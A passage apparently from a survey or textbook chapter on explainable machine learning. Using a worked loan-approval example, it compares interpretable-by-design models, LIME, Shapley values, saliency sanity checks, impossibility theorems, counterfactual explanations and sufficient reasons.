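*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which reworks Guidotti's scheme, assigns model explanation to global methods and outcome explanation to local ones. This is reasonable for surrogates, but not for everything people want to know about a model. "Among people with a steady job, the lender approves those with low debt or a guarantor" describes the model's behaviour, but only in four of the table's eight cases. A description of what one unit detects is also about the model, but it explains little about the model's outputs. The same statement can explain both a model and an output. For example, the full loan rule describes the lender's behaviour in all eight cases and is a good answer to the applicant's question about her own case.

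The distinction between interpretability by design and post hoc explanation is also separate from the distinction between explaining a model and explaining its outputs. The decision tree with ten thousand leaves is designed so that a short, readable path of questions explains each output exactly. But anyone who wants to understand the whole tree would need a post hoc summary. Lipton allows for this by suggesting that simulatability may take two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

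Rudin gives a similar example from lending. A model could consist of hundreds of conditions, each enough for a refusal, and the lender would only have to show each applicant one condition that she met. In this form, the loan rule is "refuse if (no steady job and no guarantor) or (high debt and no guarantor)". The refused applicant meets only the condition about debt, so that condition is a complete reason for her refusal.

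It can be unclear whether a neural network's explanation is by design. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether the interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Suppose a network reads an applicant's letter, estimates J, D and G, and passes only these three values to the loan rule. If an official corrects D from 0 to 1, the decision may change, so the design passes the test, although the part that reads the letter is still a black box. Engineers sometimes add a side channel that lets other information from the letter reach the decision. This can improve accuracy, but the three values may then not fully account for a refusal. Gao and colleagues still count such hybrids as interpretable by design, though less faithful.

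To count as interpretable, a design must also have components that engineers intended from the start for people to understand. Without this condition, an ordinary network could pass the test once a researcher worked out what one of its units does, because that unit also lies on the path and changing it affects the output.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that people should not rely on post hoc explanations for consequential decisions. Her argument has roughly these steps:

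1. A post hoc explanation is a simpler model that imitates a black box.
2. If it matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead and wouldn't need the black box.
3. So if they do need the black box, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
4. People usually can't tell which inputs these are, so they can't trust the explanation in any given case, or the black box either.
5. Consequential decisions require models that people can check and trust.
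6. Models that are interpretable by design provide their own faithful explanations, usually without a loss of accuracy.

She concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for such decisions.

Step 2 holds only for explanations that people can understand, which excludes a list of all a network's parameters. Step 2 also concerns only the black box's outputs, not its mechanisms. This limitation supports Rudin's argument, because an explanation that reproduces every output might still misdescribe how the black box works.

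Step 1 is the weakest, because many explanations don't imitate the whole model. "The lender refuses everyone with high debt and no guarantor" is true without exception and explains the applicant's refusal, but it couldn't replace the model because it doesn't cover anyone else. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being wrong. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations may leave out too much to be useful. She shows salience maps for the same picture that look nearly identical whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". This is a good objection to those maps, but not to the statement about debt and guarantors. In practice, checking that such a statement has no exceptions is easy for eight cases but may be impossible for a large network.

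For step 4, Rudin describes an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. The lender could check that the two models agree on the applicant's case, but this would only confirm that the explanation gives the right output for her present circumstances. The explanation could still mislead her about the effect of paying off her debt, as the simplification that mentions only guarantors would.

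Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin on behalf of scientists. Oh argues that any trained model, interpretable or not, only approximates the phenomenon, and that science often progresses through simplifications. On this view, post hoc explanations can contribute to knowledge if researchers acknowledge their limits and test the hypotheses they suggest. The argument is convincing for research, where others can run an experiment before anyone relies on the result, but it gives little help to a refused applicant or a prisoner, who can't run one.

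*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) challenges step 6. Many designs that researchers presented as inherently interpretable later turned out not to give faithful explanations, and attention is the best-known example. This is a reason to test such designs, but it hardly applies to a short rule that people can check by hand.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of a model, however good, would not correct errors in the data entered into it. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant, so if people make a mistake in 1% of the entries, most defendants will have at least one error in their records. A model with only a handful of inputs would have fewer of these errors.

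### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

If interpretable models were much less accurate, a lender or hospital might reasonably prefer a black box despite these problems. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. One of her examples is a model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offences, which is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show how well a complex trained model could do.

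Rudin's lending example is better. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead. She reports that it performed as well as the black boxes, and it won a prize. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy considerably.

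Rudin suggests a general reason for such results. Many different models often fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If this set is large, it probably includes a simple model. For example, if the lender's records contained nobody who had low debt but neither a job nor a guarantor, the loan rule and "approve if D or G" would fit them equally well, and the lender could use the simpler one. This is a reason to expect that accurate simple models often exist, but it doesn't prove that one exists for every task.

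Other evidence on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, mostly shows small losses:

- *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.
- *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks, in which black boxes were more accurate but the penalty for using interpretable models was limited. It also describes a study of public policy that found no direct trade-off.
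- *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable neural network that matched all the standard black boxes on two datasets and fell slightly below two of them on another. It also beat simpler interpretable models on nearly every dataset, so the simpler models did sacrifice some accuracy.

The loss depends on the task. An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up:

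F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The sum J + D + 2G is an additive model that reproduces the loan rule exactly. But no such sum could represent a lender who approves people with exactly one of two features, because the effect of each feature depends on the other. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models compete well with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy where complex interactions between features dominate. Interpretable models can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

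Rudin reports that networks that classify images using typical parts were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which she co-wrote, says there is no reason to expect an interpretable robotic surgeon to be worse than a black box. Nobody had built and compared the two kinds of surgeon, so this claim was an extrapolation from image classification.

### Large language models

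The trade-off is much harder to dismiss for language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on language models trained with most of their parameters set to zero. The parts of these models needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Setting more parameters to zero made the models easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models did better on both counts. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), training such models takes substantially more computing power, and it is still difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. That is roughly the size of ResNet and hundreds of times smaller than a language model with 7 billion parameters.

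Rudin has accepted that post hoc methods are sometimes needed. She and nine co-authors wrote the position paper *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026). *Position* favors interpretable models "when feasible" but grants that nobody knows how to build many modern models that way, including large language models. It says post hoc methods are often the only tools available for these models. It also calls the results of such methods explanations, a use of the word that Rudin had earlier wanted to stop.

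This concession does not affect her argument about lending and criminal justice, because the concession covers only models with no known interpretable alternative. In an earlier paper, Rudin discussed two possible laws for consequential decisions. One would ban a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. The other, weaker law would require organisations introducing black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Under either law, a lender with ordinary tabular data would have good reason to try an interpretable model first. A lender that wanted a language model to judge applicants' letters might find no interpretable model that performed as well. It would then have to decide whether post hoc methods, which Moshkovitz and colleagues describe as unreliable and sensitive to arbitrary choices, were good enough to justify using the language model.

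## Local and global explanations

Post hoc explanations differ in how many cases they cover, and anyone relying on one needs to know which cases it holds for. A local explanation concerns one output or a model's behaviour near one input, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. Many useful explanations fall in between, covering a group of cases such as all applicants with a steady job.

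### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple surrogate to a black box near one input. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to run the black box and never looks inside it. It has five steps:

1. Describe the input as a list of ones and zeros that people can understand. In a text, each entry might stand for a word, and in a picture, for a patch of similar pixels.
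2. Make many variants by removing random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the black box on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is lower the more it differs from the original.
5. Choose a few features and fit a linear model to the black box's outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted variants count most.

In symbols, the explanation of f at the input x is the model g that minimises

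L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a variant, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D measures distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

A miniature version works for the refused applicant (J=1, D=0, G=0). It uses only her own case and the three people who differ from her in one feature:

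| J | D | G | Lender's decision | Surrogate: D + G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

D + G is the only linear formula that fits all four cases. Like the simplification "approve people with low debt or a guarantor", it is reliable for the applicant as long as she keeps her job. But it gives a score of 1 to someone with low debt, no job and no guarantor, and the lender refuses that person.

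LIME itself also uses more distant variants, so its results depend on σ. Suppose all eight cases enter the fit, and each difference from the applicant divides a case's weight by some factor. The surrogate's coefficients are then:

| Factor | J | D | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely large | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 1 (all cases count equally) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

As the factor shrinks, the explanation gradually shifts from describing the applicant's surroundings to describing the whole rule. The objective doesn't determine which factor is right. Two runs of LIME can also differ because it draws its variants at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

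### Shapley values

Another popular method borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

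where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when one knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the eight loan cases are equally likely. Someone who knows nothing about the applicant expects approval with probability 5/8, or 15/24. Learning that she has a steady job raises this to 18/24, learning that her debt is high lowers it to 12/24, and learning that she has no guarantor lowers it to 0. The changes depend on the order in which the facts arrive, so the formula averages over all six orders:

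| Order | Change due to J | Change due to D | Change due to G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J, D, G | +3/24 | −6/24 | −12/24 |
| J, G, D | +3/24 | −12/24 | −6/24 |
| D, J, G | 0 | −3/24 | −12/24 |
| D, G, J | 0 | −3/24 | −12/24 |
| G, J, D | +6/24 | −12/24 | −9/24 |
| G, D, J | 0 | −6/24 | −9/24 |
| Average | +2/24 | −7/24 | −10/24 |

The three averages add up to −15/24, which takes the average output of 15/24 to her actual result of 0.

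Lundberg and Lee consider all methods that express an output as a base value plus one number per feature. They prove that Shapley values are the only such numbers with three properties. The numbers and the base value add up to the output exactly, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee these properties, but Lundberg and Lee found other weights that make the same kind of regression yield Shapley values, a version they call Kernel SHAP. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so software usually has to estimate the values from samples.

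The theorem guarantees a single answer only after someone has chosen what to compare the applicant with. This choice plays the same role in the calculation as van Fraassen's contrast-class does in an explanation. If the comparison is with her neighbour, who has low debt but is otherwise like her, the formula assigns −1 to debt and nothing to the other features. If the comparison is with her cousin, who has a guarantor, it assigns the whole −1 to the missing guarantor.

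### Two correct answers

The surrogate gives the applicant's job no weight and the Shapley calculation gives it +2/24, and both are right. The surrogate describes what would happen if she changed one feature, and she would still be refused if she lost her job. The Shapley value describes how her having a job shifts the expected result, starting from an applicant about whom nothing is known. Her job raises the expected result because people with jobs get more loans on average.

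The signs differ too. Debt has a coefficient of +1 in the surrogate, because low debt would help, and a Shapley value of −7/24, because the applicant's debt isn't low. The two explanations differ partly because they use different units. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so the surrogate D + G converts to −1/2 for debt, −1/2 for the guarantor and 0 for the job. After this conversion the signs match, but the explanations still differ on the job.

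An applicant who wants the loan next time should therefore use the surrogate. If she read +2/24 as advice, she might stay in a job she disliked to help this application, although leaving it would not affect the decision. The Shapley value counts as local because it explains a single output, but it depends on how the lender treats people very unlike her.

### Averages over all applicants

Partial dependence is a common global summary. To calculate it for one feature, an analyst sets that feature to the same value in every case, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the outputs. For the loan rule, the average approval rate rises from 1/2 to 3/4 with a steady job, from 1/2 to 3/4 with low debt, and from 1/4 to 1 with a guarantor. These increases of 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 equal the coefficients of the surrogate that counts all cases equally.

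These numbers are correct, but they don't show that a job and low debt help only in combination. A lender that gave each applicant a score of J/4 + D/4 + 3G/4 would have identical partial dependence, even though a job would add 1/4 to the score regardless of debt. Under the loan rule, a job changes the decision only for people with low debt and no guarantor. Effects can also cancel out. If a lender approved people with exactly one of two features, the average approval rate would be 1/2 with or without either feature, so partial dependence would make both look irrelevant.

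Dividing the cases into groups can reveal what an average hides. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, automate this with an algorithm that repeatedly splits the inputs into regions where features interact less or depend less on one another. One of their examples contains the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is equally often 1 and −1. The average effect of X₁ is zero, but it is 3X₁ in one region and −3X₁ in the other. The loan rule splits neatly into three groups:

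- People with a guarantor: approve everyone.
- People with neither a guarantor nor a job: refuse everyone.
- People with a job but no guarantor: approve those with low debt.

At most one feature matters within each group, so the results of different methods have little room to differ. But the refused applicant is in the third group, where nobody has a guarantor. Shapley values calculated within that group assign −1/2 to her debt and nothing to her missing guarantor. Unless the explanation also included the group definitions, she would not learn that she could get the loan by finding a guarantor.

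### Adding up local explanations

Local explanations combine into a correct global explanation if each one is exact over a stated range. For example, "With a job, you need low debt or a guarantor" and "Without a job, you need a guarantor" together make up the full loan rule. Local explanations of a linear model also combine correctly, because the model's coefficients are the same everywhere.

Local surrogates for other models usually can't be averaged in this way. For someone with low debt, no job and no guarantor, the surrogate based on one-feature changes is J + G. Averaging this with the first applicant's surrogate, D + G, gives J/2 + D/2 + G. The average scores both applicants 1/2, although the lender refuses both and each applicant's own surrogate correctly gives 0. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a similar problem with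 language. When LIME was used to explain why a neural network rated "This is not bad" as positive, it gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the combination was responsible. The weight for "bad" would mislead anyone who assumed it applied to other sentences.

Analysts often ignore the signs of Shapley values and average them to get one global score per feature. For the loan rule, this gives 3/24 for job, 3/24 for debt and 9/24 for guarantor. With the signs included, all three averages are zero. The average for job doesn't show that its value, ignoring sign, varies from 1/24 to 7/24 between applicants. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners typically discard features with small averages. This can be a mistake if a feature matters a great deal for a few people. If nearly every applicant had a guarantor, the average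 for job would be tiny, but a lender that stopped asking about jobs could no longer apply its rule to applicants without one.

Another option is to show people a few varied local explanations and let them generalise. Ribeiro and colleagues select these with an algorithm designed to cover the important features without repetition. To test whether people can generalise correctly, they used the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They had deliberately trained it badly, on 20 hand-picked pictures. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students also saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is encouraging, but the fault was unusually simple, and no control group took a second look without explanations.

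### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanations conflict in practice and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 of them said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, for example about which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

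The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using two tabular datasets as well as one of news text and one of images. On the news text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient-based methods had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

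Some of the measures are hard to interpret. For the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of seven. Two random selections of five would share 71% of their features on average, so a fairly high overlap means little. A low score needn't mean that either method is wrong. The surrogate D + G and the Shapley values pick the same two main features for the refused applicant, but score zero for agreement on signs.

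The results suggest that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by how far the input is from a reference point.

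Later work has made this diagnosis more precise. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, classify methods by how they handle interactions and how they handle dependence between features. Herbinger and colleagues show that, for methods with the same target and scope, these two choices account for all the disagreement within that framework. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking, before reporting a conflict, that the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline and the same way of averaging over unknown features, and have small estimation errors. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a substantive disagreement.

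Practitioners rarely seem to do anything like this. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations. When a conflict involved Kernel SHAP, people chose it 67% of the time, often citing its theory or its popularity for tabular data. The paper also reports that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or expressed uncertainty about how to resolve disagreements, but this figure comes from only the 14 people who said they encountered the problem in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no method and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

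Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps SHAP fixed, compares models that make the same predictions, and finds that their attributions can still differ. For example, the loan rule and the simpler "approve if D or G" can fit a lender's records equally well, but the Shapley value of the applicant's job, computed over all eight cases, is +2/24 under the loan rule and zero under the simpler one.

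### Randomisation tests for salience maps

Explanation methods could agree with each other and still be wrong, since their explanations might not depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this dependence. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true ones. A method whose maps stay the same can't be showing what the network learned.

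Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed even when the network's parameters were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that outlines objects without a trained model. A person could easily mistake such an outline of a bird for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

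Integrated gradients passes the randomisation test if one compares its scores, but not if one looks at its maps. After randomisation, the signs of the scores bore almost no relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird was still visible. This is because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which keeps the image visible even when the gradients are noise.

Passing the tests is weak evidence for a method, because a map can change with the parameters and still misdescribe what the parameters do. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a way to rule methods out, not as a full evaluation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that even a failure may not be conclusive, because the results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object, a map of a random network may highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used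 pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random network.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether people can use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change in one feature. Their theorem covers every method that is both "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete in this sense if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. (Gilpin and colleagues use the word differently.) A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get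 from its own function alone.

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. She sees the attribution and guesses. Let the specificity be her worst-case chance of being right among models where the score rises, and the sensitivity her worst-case chance among models where it falls. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin.

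If a model's only feature is income, completeness requires income's attribution to equal the gap between a person's score and the average score. This gap depends partly on how the model scores people with very different incomes, so changing the model only for those people can produce any attribution. An attribution of zero is therefore compatible with a score that rises or falls steeply around the person's own income.

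The proof requires features that are continuous or at least take many values, a baseline that includes distant cases, and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently near a case and far from it. Neural networks are flexible enough. Linear models aren't, and most methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to the loan rule, which has three yes-or-no features, but the applicant's job illustrates the same gap, since it has a positive Shapley value even though changing it makes no difference.

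The theorem is about worst cases, so explanation methods might still do better on ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each and checking 20 examples per dataset. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

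These experiments involved changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, which favours methods that measure slopes. The image experiments also used single pixels as features, though people rarely want to know about one pixel. The results are strong evidence against using SHAP to advise people on small changes. They don't show that Shapley values fail to measure a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, which is how they are defined.

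For specific questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs could reveal a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. The refused applicant would need only three runs, one for each feature.

### Correlated features and complex models

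Two further results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it puts every feature in order. The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean. For example, suppose nearly everyone with a steady job also has a regular salary payment. One training run may produce a model that relies on the job, and another an equally accurate model that relies on the salary. A single ranking of these two features must misdescribe at least one of the models. As a compromise, the paper proposes averaging over many models and leaving the features within a correlated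 group unranked.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask the more general question of how much an explanation reveals beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models a person considers possible and remove those that conflict with the explanation. Roughly, the explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on other inputs.

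The loan rule is a favourable case. Of the 256 possible rules for three yes-or-no features, 128 refuse the applicant. If she knows that D + G is exact for her and for the three people one change away, 16 rules remain. If she instead knows her three Shapley values and that they were calculated with all eight cases equally likely, only the lender's actual rule remains, though hardly any applicant could work this out.

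A local explanation of a complex model may not be informative. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep, and that gradients are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. Explaining a finite number of cases instead of one doesn't help. Both methods become informative if the possible models are suitably restricted, for example by limiting how deep the tree can be, or how steep and curved the function can be. A lender could therefore make a SHAP explanation more useful by also telling the applicant how deep its decision tree is, as long as the tree is shallow enough.

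## Counterfactual explanations and sufficient reasons

A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, so people don't have to infer this from feature scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that denies a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. They propose such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The explanations suit people's preference for contrasts, and a lender can provide them without revealing how its model works. Wachter and colleagues thought this could reconcile the interests of companies and the people they judge. They read the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as containing no legally binding right to an explanation.

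### The nearest input with a different output

A counterfactual in their sense changes some features and keeps all the others constant. Ideally it changes as little as possible. To find one, a program holds the trained model f fixed and searches for an input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual input, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between two inputs. The first term penalises x′ for missing the desired output, and the second for being far from x. In practice, the program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. It also restarts from several random points, because a search can get stuck, and the different results can serve as alternative explanations.

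If the distance d counts the features that change, the refused applicant (J=1, D=0, G=0) has two nearest counterfactuals, one with low debt and one with a guarantor. If the lender counts a change in debt double, only the one with a guarantor is nearest. The loan rule is the same in both cases, so the difference in explanations comes only from the choice of distance.

Wachter and colleagues suggest the following distance as a default:

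d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Dividing by it means that changing a feature adds less to the total distance if that feature varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, while adding up squared differences tends to produce small changes to many. The formula needs adjusting for most yes-or-no features, because the MAD is zero whenever more than half of the people have the same value.

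They tested three distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the entrance exam (LSAT) and their race. A prediction of 0 meant an average grade. One white student with a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39 had a prediction of 0.17, and the program looked for the nearest input that would give 0:

| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
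| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared differences | 1.5 | 38.4 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Absolute differences divided by the MAD | 3.1 | 34.0 |

All three describe the same network, but the first suggests that the prediction depended mainly on the student's GPA, and the last suggests that it depended on the exam. The first distance favours changing the GPA simply because GPAs are smaller numbers. For two other students, it produced GPAs of −1.6 and 8.4.

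### Inputs, causes and advice

"With low debt, and everything else unchanged, the lender would have approved you" is a claim about the model, and the table of eight cases proves it. It doesn't imply that the lender will approve the applicant if she pays off her debt. That is a causal claim about the world, and it would be false if paying off the debt meant selling her car and losing her job.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave causes out. They point out that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to lay people, and that one use of counterfactuals is to help people find errors in their data. This is a good defence for finding errors, because if the lender has recorded the applicant's debt wrongly, correcting the record changes D without affecting her job. It is much weaker when she wants advice. Some researchers add causal models to counterfactuals, but Artelt,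 Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, note that such models are often unknown, so someone has to estimate them from data or define them with experts.

Recourse is advice on how to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) sets out further assumptions it depends on. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. The applicant can't just set D to 1; she has to repay the debt, and different ways of repaying it have different side effects. Another is that the training data can be used to compare features, as in the MAD formula. But the spread of other people's debts is a poor guide to how hard it would be for her to pay off her own. A third is that a feature matters only for the decision at hand,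 although she may need her savings for rent. A fourth is that the lender will still be using the same model when she reapplies.

### Sufficient reasons

A counterfactual says what would have changed a decision. Researchers who apply formal logic to explanation have also defined the opposite, a set of facts that guarantees the decision. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced these as "PI-explanations", after the prime implicants of logic. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call them sufficient reasons. The input's values on a set of features S are a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

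f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible input z

and if this stops being true when any feature is removed from S. A sufficient reason is "smallest" only in the sense that it contains nothing superfluous, and the same decision may have another one with fewer features.

The refused applicant's only sufficient reason is {D=0, G=0}. With high debt and no guarantor, she would be refused with or without a job. Neither condition alone guarantees refusal, because the lender approves people with high debt if they have a guarantor, and people without a guarantor if they have a steady job and low debt.

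An applicant with all three advantages has two sufficient reasons for approval, {G=1} and {J=1, D=1}. Darwiche and Hirth allow a "because" statement only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. The lender can therefore say that it refused the first applicant because she had high debt and no guarantor, but it can't name one combination as the reason for approving the second. It can say that it would approve him even if he had no guarantor, because he has a steady job and low debt.

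*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) contrasts these guarantees with popular methods such as LIME, whose explanations can be consistent with both an approval and a refusal, as "high debt" would be under the loan rule. Marques-Silva also argues that even models that are interpretable by design need sufficient reasons. Suppose the lender uses a decision tree that checks the job first, then debt, then the guarantor. The applicant's path is "steady job, high debt, no guarantor", which includes her job although it made no difference, like the birth control pills in Salmon's example. This shows that reading off a path is not always the best way to explain a decision, but it does not undermine Rudin's case for such models, because the path is still a true and complete account of what the tree did.

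### How the two kinds of explanation are related

Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons contain the same information in different forms. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) call a set of features a contrastive explanation if changing them can alter the output but changing only some of them cannot. The refused applicant has two, {D} and {G}. They prove that the sufficient reasons are exactly the smallest sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. The smallest set that shares a feature with both {D} and {G} is {D, G}, which is her sufficient reason. In the other direction, the smallest sets that share a feature with {D, G} are {D} and {G}, her contrastive explanations.

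Fixing a set of features guarantees the decision exactly when the set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If the set misses an explanation entirely, all the features in that explanation are free to change, and changing them can alter the output. If it includes a feature from each, no combination of changes to the remaining features can alter the output.

For the applicant with all three advantages, the sufficient reasons {G} and {J, D} correspond to the contrastive explanations {J, G} and {D, G}. He would lose the loan if he lost his guarantor and either his job or his low debt. Because of the theorem, an algorithm that finds one kind of explanation can also be used to list the other.

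A contrastive explanation names features but not their new values. This makes no difference with yes-or-no features. But if the lender recorded debt in ten bands, the explanation {debt} would mean only that at least one other band would have led to approval, and the applicant would need a counterfactual to find out which one.

### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, start from nine properties, or axioms, that a method for generating counterfactuals might have:

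- Success: it always returns at least one explanation.
- Non-Triviality: it never returns an empty explanation.
- Equivalence: it returns the same explanations for all inputs with the same output.
- Feasibility: an explanation contains only values that the input has.
- Coreness: an explanation contains only values shared by every input with that output.
- Sceptical Validity: changing exactly the values in the explanation always changes the output, whatever the new values are.
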